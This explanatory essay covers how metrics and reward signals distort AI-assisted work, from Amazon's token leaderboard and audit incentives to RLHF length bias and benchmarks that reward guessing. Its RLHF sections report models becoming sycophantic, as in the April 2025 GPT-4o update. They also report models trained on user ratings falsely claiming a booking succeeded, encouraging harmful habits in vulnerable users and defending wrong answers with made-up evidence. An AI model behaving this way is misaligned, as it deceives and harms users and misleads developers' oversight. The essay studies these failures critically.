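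Amazon closed its ranking, Kirorank, on May 29. The company officially said Kirorank had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI, but employees told 404 Media they suspected the real reasons were cheating and cost. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff that the ranking had created extra costs, according to The Decoder. Amazon also told Fortune (2026) that Kirorank was a trial version that only some employees used. These explanations are compatible, since a ranking can persuade people to try a tool and later encourage them to use it wastefully.

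Heavy token use could be expensive. In the ABC News story, Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain & Company, told the Associated Press that big clients' token costs had been doubling almost every other month. A bill that doubles every two months grows 64-fold in a year. At $200 a month per developer, a company with 20,000 developers already spends $4 million a month. Companies responded by sending easy requests to cheaper models and rewarding heavy use less. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, lists Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Uber among the companies that dropped or cut back their token leaderboards.

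The effect on the work is harder to establish. The Miami Herald reports that Amazon's costs rose and business value did not, but without a comparison group nobody can tell what the developers would have produced otherwise. Gong and colleagues' comparison of branches at the medical-device company is better evidence that a lower usage target can cut waste without hurting the work.

### What Amazon measures now

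According to the Miami Herald, Amazon has replaced token counts with "normalised deployments," which count AI-assisted code that is in use. This measures value better than a token count does, because the code has passed review and testing. But developers could still raise the figure by splitting one deployment into three, or by using AI for changes that don't need it.

In October, Amazon published a memo to its software engineers, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026). In it, Terkowitz calls token use, adoption of AI tools and counts of code changes "deeply flawed" metrics, and warns that using them as targets could increase costs and complexity. He would rather measure long-term outcomes, but acknowledges that these arrive late and are hard to measure and to separate from other trends. He also invites engineers to explain where AI doesn't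 help them, and says he regards such cases as findings rather than failings.

In his memo, Terkowitz warns against turning usage metrics into targets. He also writes that the metrics "correlate well with the outputs that matter" and that he expects them to continue doing so for some time. The story changed as it spread. The technology site Slashdot ran an excerpt from a Tom's Hardware article on the memo under the headline *Amazon Finds 'Tokenmaxxing' Lacks Productivity Gains* (2026), although Terkowitz did not report that heavy users produce no more than others.

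The correlation between AI use and output doesn't prove that AI use raises output, since strong teams may adopt new tools sooner. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes Terkowitz's sensible suggestion that managers compare people near the bottom and top of their team's AI usage, asking why the first group uses so little and whether the second produces correspondingly more. But he also thinks it is appropriate to use these metrics, with care, when considering careers and an organization's performance. Employees could reasonably conclude that usage still matters for promotion, which gives them a reason to inflate it.

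### Solved problems and mathematical understanding

A count can replace the goal even when the thing counted is difficult and valuable. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, objected to AI companies using famous unsolved problems as a benchmark. Their statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, argues that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding.

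The number of problems solved used to be a good proxy for mathematical understanding, because solving a famous problem usually required inventing ideas that explained why the answer was true and that other people could use elsewhere. An AI system might produce a correct proof that is too long or obscure for anyone to learn much from it. If companies compete on the number of problems solved, they have little reason to spend time making the proofs understandable.

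There are still good reasons to solve the problems. Mathematicians have proved many theorems by assuming that some conjecture is true, so a proof of the conjecture establishes all the theorems that depend on it. A counterexample can save people years of trying to prove something false. Even a hard-to-follow proof gives mathematicians something to study and simplify. A fairer target would count a solution when it appears and give more credit when someone explains it well enough for other mathematicians to use its ideas.

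### Illustrators who stopped sooner

Rewarding quality directly doesn't guarantee that people will spend more time on it, because they also consider how much another hour would improve the work. In *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025) tested how AI affects this decision with 219 artists in China. They describe the artists as professional illustrators, but many were students, and only about a quarter had ever worked full-time in art or design.

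Each artist illustrated two passages from novels and had up to 150 minutes for each illustration. The researchers randomly chose 168 artists to receive an AI image generator for the second illustration, while the other 51 drew both without AI. Experts who didn't know who had used AI scored the finished work from 0 to 100. They also scored snapshots taken every 15 minutes. Every artist received 100 yuan, and the eight best illustrations in each round won prizes of 2,000 to 10,000 yuan.

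Artists who used AI reached an average score of 53 in 15 minutes, compared with an hour without it. Their illustrations stopped improving measurably after about an hour with AI, but kept improving for about two hours without it. Access to AI cut the average time spent by 24 minutes. Average quality rose slightly, by 0.15 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

Despite the paper's title, the artists don't seem to have cared less about quality when they used AI. They were more likely to stop when the previous 15 minutes had brought little improvement, and this relationship was about as strong with AI as without it. They applied the same rule in both cases, but their work stopped improving sooner with AI.

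Chen and colleagues also report that 36% of the artists with access to AI produced a worse second illustration, and conclude that for these people the loss of motivation outweighed the benefit of the tool. This doesn't follow, because about half of the artists would be expected to score lower on their second illustration by chance even if AI had no effect. Some of the 36% may have done worse because they stopped early, but we can't tell how many from this figure.

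For a company that needs decent illustrations, saving 24 minutes with no loss of average quality is a clear gain. A company that needs exceptional ones has more reason to worry, because its artists must keep working when each extra hour improves the result only slightly. Chen and colleagues suggest that companies aim either for the highest quality or for a standard "good enough" level, since anything in between may cost too much for what it adds. The image generator dates from 2024, and with a newer one, extra effort might keep improving the images for longer.

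The experiment can't show which pay rule works best, because everyone had the same one. The prizes also gave little incentive to artists who had no hope of reaching the top eight. Noy and Zhang's bonus for high grades didn't reduce the time people saved with ChatGPT. A direct test would randomly assign AI users to payment by the piece, by graded quality or by the hour.

### Measuring outcomes

The employer could reward what the work achieves, as Terkowitz prefers. The analyst's firm might base rewards on the share of clients who renew their contracts. This gives the analyst a reason to care about quality that the firm can't see. But the analyst could game the measure by taking only the easiest clients or writing what clients want to hear. Client feedback is also biased, since unhappy clients speak up more often and the most important ones may be too busy to respond.

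People can also fake outcomes. Holmström describes how the bank Wells Fargo rewarded branch managers for selling additional products to existing customers. As the targets rose, some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The fake accounts earned the bank an estimated $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties. AI makes some outcomes easier to fake, so a firm that counts positive customer reviews, for example, should find out who wrote them.

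### Pairing volume with quality

LeadDev recommends combining measures of activity with others such as rework, the burden on reviewers, and the *change failure rate* (the share of software changes that cause a problem). Developers would then gain less from submitting more code if it also caused more failures.

A team can easily dilute its failure rate when AI can produce harmless changes with almost no effort. If 5 of the team's 50 changes fail, its failure rate is 10%. Adding 50 trivial changes that can't fail cuts the rate to 5% and doubles the volume, so both measures improve even though the software is no more reliable. Counting failures instead of calculating a rate prevents this, but gives people a reason to avoid difficult changes or leave failures unreported.

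A firm that adds a second target also can't keep a strong reward for volume. In Holmström's analysis, if two tasks compete for the same hours and both are essential, the rewards for them must be equally strong, or people will neglect the one that pays less. But a strong reward for a poorly measured task makes pay depend heavily on luck, so both rewards have to be fairly weak.

### Audits and deferred pay

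Random audits let a firm examine some of the work closely without rechecking all of it. They work only if analysts don't earn more by skipping the checks. In the piece-rate example, an analyst with AI earns $33 an hour by checking and $100 an hour by not checking. If the analyst cares only about money, each unchecked report must cost the analyst an average of at least $67. Without AI, $33 would be enough.

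The next table shows the penalties this requires if one unchecked report in ten contains an error and checking catches every error.

| What triggers the penalty | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| An error found when the firm audits one report in ten | $3,333 | $6,667 |
| No evidence of checking when the firm audits one report in ten | $333 | $667 |
| An error that surfaces later, if half of them do | $667 | $1,333 |

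The first penalty equals five weeks' pay for an analyst who checks, with or without AI. The second is half a week's pay, and the third is one week's. A firm that sets penalties as a share of weekly pay can therefore keep the same shares when it introduces AI, but penalties in fixed dollar amounts become too small.

The fine for missing checks can be much smaller than the fine for errors, because every unchecked report can trigger it. But it is also easier to evade, since an analyst could ask the assistant to write a convincing record of checks that never happened. The auditor would have to test the record, for example by asking the analyst to show where a particular figure came from. Auditing for errors avoids this problem but can punish a careful analyst harshly for one honest mistake. More frequent audits allow smaller fines, and auditing half of the reports for errors cuts the first penalty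 to one week's pay. People can game either kind of audit if they learn in advance which reports the firm will choose.

The third penalty could be *deferred pay*, where the firm holds back part of the fee and pays it only if no serious error surfaces within, say, six months. Holmström's theory supports using later information this way, and he thinks executives may still be able to cash in their incentive pay too soon. For AI-assisted work, the main advantage is that the client can find errors while using the work that a quick audit would miss.

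Deferred pay gives the analyst a reason to choose topics where mistakes are unlikely to surface, or to persuade clients not to report them. It is also less effective when people change jobs often, because one person's errors may surface only after someone else has taken over. Similarly, a self-published novelist with 21 pen names can abandon one that has collected bad reviews.

### Dividing the job

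A firm can avoid some of these problems by giving drafting and checking to different people. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a firm does better to put tasks that are easy to measure in one job, with strong incentives, and tasks that are hard to measure in another, with weak ones. Someone who drafts reports with AI for 40 hours a week would produce 40, enough to occupy two full-time checkers on fixed salaries. The three would finish as many checked reports per person as when each did both tasks.

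That calculation assumes a checker works as fast as the person who wrote the draft. If the checker needs three hours per report instead of two, because the drafter knows things the checker has to rediscover, the 40 reports will take 160 hours instead of 120. The drafter also has little reason to avoid errors that somebody else will fix. The firm could pay only for drafts that pass without major corrections, but it would have to protect the checkers from pressure to approve them.

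## Choosing the metrics that shape an assistant

Companies that develop AI assistants also set targets. They can't see whether an answer helped a client make a better decision, so they measure things such as which of two answers people prefer, how many users return the next day, and how many code suggestions programmers accept. They train the assistant on some of these measures, which changes its behavior directly, whereas a bonus only gives an analyst a reason to change. The effects appear in every draft an office produces with the assistant.

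### How ratings become behavior

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual steps:

1. The developer takes a model that has already learned from example answers and has it write two answers to each of many requests. People pick the answer they prefer.
2. The developer trains a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score, *r*. Training adjusts the scores until they predict people's choices as well as possible.
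3. The developer trains the assistant to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behavior.

This process is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Before release, developers often also test the new version on a small share of users, compare its usage numbers with the old version's, and keep whichever does better.

If the third step works perfectly, the trained assistant follows this formula:

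π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the assistant gives answer *y* to request *x*, and π_ref(y|x) is that probability before this training. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to"; the values are scaled so that the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from the earlier behavior, so the scores matter more when β is small.

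Suppose two answers to a request are equally good, and the assistant was equally likely to give either before training. Raters slightly prefer long answers, so the longer one scores 0.5 higher. In the standard model of people's choices, that gap means raters pick the longer answer 62% of the time. After training, the assistant is exp(0.5/β) times as likely to give the longer answer as the shorter one.

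| β | How many times as likely the longer answer becomes | How often the assistant gives it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 99% |

At β = 1, the assistant gives the longer answer exactly as often as raters choose it. At β = 0.1, it gives the longer answer nearly every time, even if raters only mildly prefer it. At that setting, the longer answer is less than twice as likely as the shorter one only if raters choose it less than 52% of the time.

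The bonus for length can also outweigh a difference in quality. If the shorter answer earns 0.3 points for being better, the longer one still leads by 0.2, and at β = 0.1 it is more than seven times as likely as the shorter one.

Real training only approximates the formula. Developers can also skip the separate reward model, as Rafailov and colleagues do, and train the assistant directly on people's choices. But this method is designed to match the same formula, so it would learn the same bias.

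### Longer answers

Raters tend to choose longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews research showing that longer answers are overrepresented among the preferred answers in developers' training data. Some of this preference is reasonable, since a longer answer may cover more of the question. It becomes a problem when the reward model scores answers higher for length that adds nothing.

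*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that a standard training method doubled the average answer from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on a test of chat quality. That is about 880 extra words per answer, or nearly four minutes of reading at 240 words a minute. A method that scales down the reward for long answers kept the average at 1,178 tokens and still raised the model's score on the test from 77.2 to 92.8. The paper reports that these gains were at least as large as those from standard training, so the extra words added little that the test could detect.

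Correcting for length can create a bias against long answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on school math problems, using equally correct answers of different lengths. An older model favored the longer answers, while some of the newest ones penalized them. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two corrections that made scores depend less on length but also made them worse at predicting people's choices overall. On requests where people preferred the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled.

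A reward model can also mistake features other than length for quality. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists the number of paragraphs, bold text and exclamation marks among them. As the title of *Reward Bias Substitution* suggests, a developer who removes only one of these biases may push the assistant toward the others, for example from long answers to bold headings.

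Public leaderboards that rank assistants by people's votes have the same weakness. On sites such as LMArena, visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for one. If voters choose the longer of two equally good answers 62% of the time, an assistant that writes longer answers gains a lead of about 85 points on the Elo scale used in chess. Voters also have little reason to check facts carefully, so an answer that is confident but wrong can win.

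Developers can also gain points by luck if a leaderboard lets them test several versions privately and publish only the best result. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions, and chance typically moves each score by about 10 points. On average, the best of the ten scores will be about 15 points too high. A leaderboard can prevent this by publishing every result. It can also adjust the ranking for response length, though that adjustment can overcorrect.

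### Agreeing with the user

Raters may also prefer answers that agree with them. *Sycophancy* is an assistant's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when the facts don't support it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a reply. For each question, they compared the average scores of 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers scored higher on 30% to 40% of questions.

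On the remaining questions, the reward models scored truthful answers higher. Shapira and colleagues then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. This made agreement more common on the questions where it had scored higher and less common on the others. Whether training on ratings makes an assistant more sycophantic therefore depends on which answers the ratings favor on each question.

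Average scores aren't always a reliable guide either, because strong training favors the highest scores. Suppose half of an assistant's answers correct the user and score 1. The other half agree with the user. Most of those score 0, but one in twenty is charming enough to score 2. With gentle training (β = 1), the share of agreeing answers falls from 50% to 33%. With stronger training (β = 0.2), it rises to 88%, and nearly all of those are the charming kind. A developer who checked for sycophancy only after gentle training would conclude that the ratings had reduced it.

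### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. The company trains its models with a combination of reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

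The training formula helps explain how a modest change in weighting could have such a visible effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.3 higher than a flattering one on the main signal and 0.4 lower on the users' signal. If the users' signal counts half as much as the main one, the honest answer leads by 0.1 overall and is 2.7 times as likely at β = 0.1. Weighting the two signals equally reverses the lead and makes the flattering answer 2.7 times as likely.

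OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem. The new version did well on automated tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. Users in the live test seemed to like it, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the results of the live test over the testers' impressions, which it now calls the wrong decision.

The Decoder, citing the *New York Times*, reports that daily and weekly return rates had become ChatGPT's main measures of success, and that the version that won the live test did so because its users came back more often. The team responsible for the assistant's tone had reportedly warned that this version was too sycophantic.

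The episode is good evidence that favorable usage numbers can accompany a worse product, but weaker evidence about the effect of the thumbs-up signal. The update changed several things at once, including how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with the same update without the new signal.

### Training on feedback from users

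Developers have good reasons to use feedback from users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that it is free to collect, fits the developer's commercial interests, and could help an assistant adapt to each person. To find out what could go wrong, they trained small open models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from language models simulating users.

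In one setting, users asked the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error they couldn't see. They gave poor ratings when the assistant admitted the error. After training, it often told them the booking had succeeded. In another setting, people described a harmful habit, such as drug use, and rated the assistant highly if it encouraged them. The assistant learned to do so within a few rounds of training, despite its earlier safety training.

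Most real users would not reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues repeated the second experiment with only 2% of users rewarding it. The assistant learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Harm to so few people is hard to see in a company's overall figures. If the harmful replies raised the share of thumbs-up ratings among the 2% from 50% to 90%, the overall share would rise by only 0.8 percentage points, which would look like a small improvement. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none from the affected group. Williams and colleagues also found no difference in the model trained this way when they ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

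The remedies they tested helped only partly. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the models' scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behavior. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the data worked better. In the booking task, it stopped the assistant from falsely claiming success, but the assistant began to talk people out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

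Simulated users may be easier to manipulate than real ones, and Williams and colleagues designed the settings so that manipulation would be rewarded. The experiments therefore show that this kind of training can produce targeted deception, but they don't measure how often commercial assistants deceive users this way. The booking example is the most relevant to ordinary work, because even a user who isn't gullible may give a high rating to a false report of success if they can't see what the agent did.

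### Do people come back for flattery?

Companies that count returning users have a reason to keep an assistant sycophantic if flattery brings people back. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. Across this and two similar experiments, people rated the endorsing answers 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more likely to say they would return after receiving them. But in the 800-person experiment, people who received endorsing answers came away more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

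Some of this difference may come from a dislike of criticism rather than a taste for flattery, since the other AI disapproved of people's actions. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included a neutral AI. They had 500 people talk briefly with unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants, then choose one to continue with. The sycophantic one received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging one were more likely to mention objective advice.

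Based on these figures, a company that has to pick a single default would choose the sycophantic version, even though 45% of people preferred something else. It could offer a choice of styles instead, but most people would still end up with the sycophantic one.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found the opposite preference in a different setting. Their 1,500 participants made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger, sometimes after talking with an AI. The ordinary version of the AI was already about as sycophantic as the average commercial model, offering 63% more arguments for the user's first inclination than against it. Making it more sycophantic led participants to rate it less useful and less enjoyable to use. They also seemed less willing to use it again, though the evidence for this was weaker.

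These results may fit together if people like validation only up to a point. People probably also want different things from different conversations, such as to feel understood when they describe a quarrel and to make money when they choose an investment. If developers tune an assistant on all conversations together, it could therefore review the analyst's report in a manner better suited to someone describing a quarrel.

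None of the three studies measured whether people kept using a real product for months. The *New York Times* account of the GPT-4o test does cover whether users came back, but it is secondhand and concerns only one product. There is good evidence that people often prefer a sycophantic assistant for personal advice, but it is still unclear whether flattery retains customers who use an assistant for work.

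### Accepted code suggestions

Makers of autocomplete tools can instead use the *acceptance rate*, the share of suggestions that programmers accept. Other researchers had already tracked it, assuming that a tool that contributes more code is more helpful. GitHub tested that assumption for Copilot in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022), which matched usage records with survey answers from 2,047 users. The survey asked whether people agreed with statements such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot," and the researchers averaged the answers into a score for perceived productivity.

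They expected suggestions that survived in the code to be a better sign of value, because a programmer who accepts a suggestion and then deletes it has wasted time. The table gives each measure's average per user over four weeks. It also shows how closely each measure, as a share of the suggestions shown, correlated with perceived productivity.

| | Suggestions | Share of those shown | Correlation |
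|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | 1,872 | 100% | – |
| Accepted | 504 | 27% | 0.24 |
| Still mostly unchanged after 10 minutes | 382 | 20% | 0.22 |
| Still completely unchanged after 10 minutes | 241 | 13% | 0.17 |

The simplest measure did best. GitHub's *Research* (2022) offers the explanation that programmers didn't mind reworking a suggestion if it gave them a good starting point. A measure that counts only unedited code would treat such a suggestion as a failure.

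But even the acceptance rate accounts for only about 6% of the variation in perceived productivity, which is itself a proxy. The programmers in METR's early-2025 experiment believed that AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. Ziegler and colleagues mention another experiment in which people liked Copilot but finished their tasks no faster. The acceptance rate also doesn't measure whether the code is correct, how long colleagues take to review it, or whether it slows down later work. Even for the same tool, it varies with the time of the week. American users accepted 23.5% of suggestions on weekends and 21.2% during weekday working hours.

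Ziegler and colleagues warn that a company could easily inflate the acceptance rate by cutting each suggestion in half. Suppose a tool shows 100 suggestions and programmers accept 27. If it instead shows the first half of each one, and the second half only to programmers who accept the first, it will show 127 suggestions and programmers will accept 54. The acceptance rate rises from 27% to 43%, but the programmers get the same code. The tool could also show only its 40 safest suggestions. If programmers accept 20 of them, the rate rises to 50%, but they lose seven useful suggestions.

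A developer can also train the tool on these signals. Williams and colleagues' training method needs only a good or bad label for each output, and a programmer provides one by accepting or rejecting a suggestion. Suppose the tool gains one point when a suggestion is accepted, loses *k* points when it is rejected, and gets nothing when it shows no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing the suggestion gains *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive only when *p* is above *k*/(1 + *k*). If *k* is a third, the tool should show only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance.

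A coding assistant trained to get its suggestions accepted would spare programmers many useless interruptions. But it would also learn to prefer whatever people accept most readily, which may be short and obvious code. *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo* (Bakal, Dasdan and colleagues, 2025) reports that programmers at the software company accepted 33% of Copilot's suggestions but only 20% of its suggested lines, so the accepted suggestions were on average about half as long as the rejected ones. Rewarding a tool equally for each acceptance, whatever its length, would encourage shorter suggestions.

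### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of factual knowledge give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know." A model with 10% confidence in an answer gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know." If the test subtracts *k* points for a wrong answer, guessing raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above *k*/(1 + *k*).

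| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence above which guessing pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1/3 | 25% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

The right penalty depends on what the answer is for. If a correct figure saves the analyst an hour and a wrong one loses a client ten, the penalty *k* is 10, and the assistant should answer only when it is at least 91% sure. In a brainstorming session, a wrong answer does almost no harm, so guessing is fine.

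In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue that models keep stating falsehoods with confidence partly because developers want high scores on the best-known tests, and guessing raises those scores. They recommend changing how these tests are scored instead of creating more tests for false statements.

Adding one test that penalizes mistakes may not be enough to discourage guessing. Suppose a model can correctly answer 60 of the 100 questions on every test without guessing, and has a 25% chance of guessing correctly on each of the others. If it guesses, it scores 70 on an ordinary test. On a test that subtracts a point for each mistake, it gains 10 points and loses 30, for a score of 40. If it never guesses, it scores 60 on both. With nine ordinary tests and one that penalizes mistakes, the model averages 67 if it guesses and 60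 if it doesn't. Guessing lowers its average only when more than a third of the tests penalize mistakes.

The penalty also works only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is 80% confident but correct only 60% of the time will answer when *k* is 3 and lose an average of 0.6 points per question.

Leading models differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. For the questions a model didn't get right, the company calculates how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), it reported a rate of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), it reported 59%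 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

Scoring alone can't explain this spread, because all three companies compete on much the same public tests. The companies may weigh wrong answers differently in training, and their models may differ in how well they detect questions they can't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis also ran some models at higher effort settings than others. Still, the low rates show that a company can build a leading model that seldom guesses, even while competing on those tests.

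This rate alone isn't enough for a buyer to choose by, because it leaves out how many questions the model gets right. One model might answer 50% of questions correctly and guess wrongly on 59% of the rest, while another answers 45% correctly and guesses wrongly on 4% of the rest. Out of 100 questions, the first gives 50 right answers and about 30 wrong ones, and the second gives 45 right answers and about 2 wrong ones. The first scores higher on an ordinary test, but the second is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good.

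### The case for usage metrics

Usage numbers are much cheaper and faster to collect than measures of quality. If half of an assistant's users normally return the next day, a two-day live test with 100,000 people on each version can measure a change in that rate to within half a percentage point. To find out which version does better work, the company could have experts compare 400 pairs of answers. If each comparison took 109 minutes, as long as experts needed to assess one piece of work in GDPval, this would take over 700 hours, and the result would still be uncertain by about five percentage points.

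Usage also reflects people's own choices, which are often sensible. Conlon and Schwardmann found that participants were more likely to ask for AI advice on the tasks where they later found it more useful. A developer that ignores such choices has to substitute its own opinion of what is good for people, which can also be wrong. For example, GitHub's researchers had a plausible theory that surviving code would be the better measure, but the data didn't support it.

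Users can also expose problems that a company's own tests miss. OpenAI learned how sycophantic its update was partly by monitoring feedback in the two days after release, and it says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

These arguments are strongest when users can judge the result soon and bear the consequences themselves. A programmer who runs a suggested function sees within seconds whether it works. Usage numbers are much less reliable when the user can't see the mistake, as with the failed booking, or when the consequences fall on someone else. The analyst who sends a long memo may be very satisfied with the assistant, even though thirty colleagues have to spend time reading it.

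### What could replace them

Companies could ask for ratings later, after people have had time to use an answer. In its first statement about GPT-4o, OpenAI said it planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. A later rating would reveal the false booking, because the traveler would have found out at the airport, but it might not reveal flattery. In a three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who talked with a sycophantic AI kept rating their conversations as more helpful than people who talked with a neutral one did, but they became less satisfied with their real social interactions. A company would have learned about the second effect only by asking about people's lives as well as its product. Fewer people also answer later surveys, and the company has to wait weeks for results on each version.

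Having someone other than the user rate the answers would reduce the incentive to flatter. Shapira and colleagues suspect that ratings favor agreement most when the person who asked the question also judges the reply, though they haven't tested this. Williams and colleagues add that a model usually has no information about an outside rater, so it can't tailor its manipulation to that person. But the developer has to pay outside raters, who may not know what the user needed and can also be fooled. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites research in which models trained on human ratings learned to defend wrong answers with more convincing evidence, some of it made up. The models won more approval with almost no gain in accuracy.

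The developer could instead keep the ratings and subtract points for known faults. For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that keeps training from increasing how often the assistant agrees with false claims. In the simplest case, where all agreeing answers have one score and all corrections have another, the penalty is the difference between the two. Applying the penalty requires software that can recognize when an answer endorses a false belief, which is difficult when the endorsement is only implied. Training may then favor answers that the software misjudges.

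Tracking what happens to the work afterward comes closest to measuring value. A coding tool could count suggestions that are still in use after a month and haven't needed a fix, and a research assistant could count figures that survive an audit. These outcomes take longer to measure, depend on many things besides the tool, and can require access to a customer's private files. Imai and colleagues' score for quality and effort is available sooner, but someone has to grade the quality.

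Finally, a company can let people overrule the metrics. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to block a release if testers found serious problems with the model's behavior, even if the live test looked good. This policy would probably have stopped the April update, if the testers' concerns had counted as serious enough. But it gives a few employees' tastes a lot of influence, and will sometimes delay a version that people would have been right to like. The company can still rely on the live test for most routine decisions and have experts examine a sample of answers from each winning version.

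An office can't change how an assistant was trained, but it can test for the effects before choosing one. It could take fifty questions with known answers from past reports and ask each one twice, once neutrally and once with a wrong figure that the analyst claims to believe. If the assistant gets 45 right when asked neutrally and only 30 when the analyst suggests a wrong figure, its tendency to agree with the analyst lowered its score by 15. Adding some questions that the files can't answer would show how often the assistant guesses. The test would take a day or two to prepare, and the office would need to repeat it whenever the developer updates the model.

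## Choosing between many drafts and careful ones

An AI assistant can write ten drafts of a report almost as easily as one. Suppose the quality of its drafts follows a bell curve, and someone can always recognize the best. The best of ten unrelated drafts would on average be 1.54 standard deviations better than a typical draft, a level that beats about 94% of all drafts. The best of 100 would be 2.51 standard deviations better, so the last 90 drafts together add less than the first ten.

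Drafts from the same assistant are not unrelated, though. If one of them misreads the client's question, the others probably do too, and choosing between them can't fix that. The person choosing also makes mistakes. Allowing for both gives this formula:

Expected gain = *m* × √(1 − ρ) × *r*

Here *m* is 1.54 for ten drafts and 2.51 for 100, and ρ is the correlation in quality between drafts. The last term, *r*, is the correlation between the chooser's scores and the true quality of drafts of the same piece. If ρ and *r* are both 0.5, the gain from ten drafts is 1.54 × 0.71 × 0.5, or 0.54 standard deviations. The chosen draft is then better than only about 71% of drafts.

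| | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Ten drafts, ρ = 0.5, *r* = 0.5 | 0.54 |
| 100 drafts instead of ten | 0.89 |
| Ten unrelated drafts (ρ = 0) | 0.77 |
| Ten drafts and a better chooser (*r* = 0.75) | 0.82 |
| Ten unrelated drafts and a better chooser | 1.15 |

Going from ten drafts to 100 brings the largest gain of any single change, but somebody has to read the extra 90. The original chooser would need nearly 60 drafts to do as well as the better chooser does with ten. Once drafts take almost no effort to produce, most of the work is in reading them, so an office should usually improve its judgment and the variety of its drafts before it asks for more.

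Averaging several people's scores is one way to improve judgment. If four choosers each have an *r* of 0.5 and make unrelated mistakes, their average has an *r* of 0.76. Having four people read ten drafts each takes 40 readings, still fewer than one person would need for the same result. Reading more slowly may help less. In two hours, a chooser can spend 12 minutes on each of ten drafts or 30 minutes on each of four. Reading four is better only if the extra time raises *r* from 0.5 to at least 0.75.

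Noy and Zhang's graders give a rough idea of what *r* might be in an office. Their scores correlated at 0.44 with one another. If their mistakes were unrelated, this implies a correlation of about 0.66 with the quality they were judging. But they graded work by different people, and ten drafts from one assistant are probably harder to tell apart. Using AI may also weaken the chooser's judgment, as it seems to have done at Procter & Gamble, where people with AI were worse at picking their best idea.

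The formula also assumes that the chooser's mistakes follow a bell curve. Suppose instead that one draft in a hundred contains an invented statistic so striking that the chooser always picks it. The chance of getting at least one such draft is 10% with ten drafts and 63% with 100, so asking for more drafts can make the final report worse.

Many drafts are most useful when only the best one matters and a test can identify it, as when an advertiser runs dozens of ads and counts the clicks. An analyst without such a test should compare the gain from choosing among several drafts with the gain from editing one. Editing one draft for two hours is better than picking from ten if it would raise the draft's quality by more than 0.54 standard deviations.

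### People at different stages of the work

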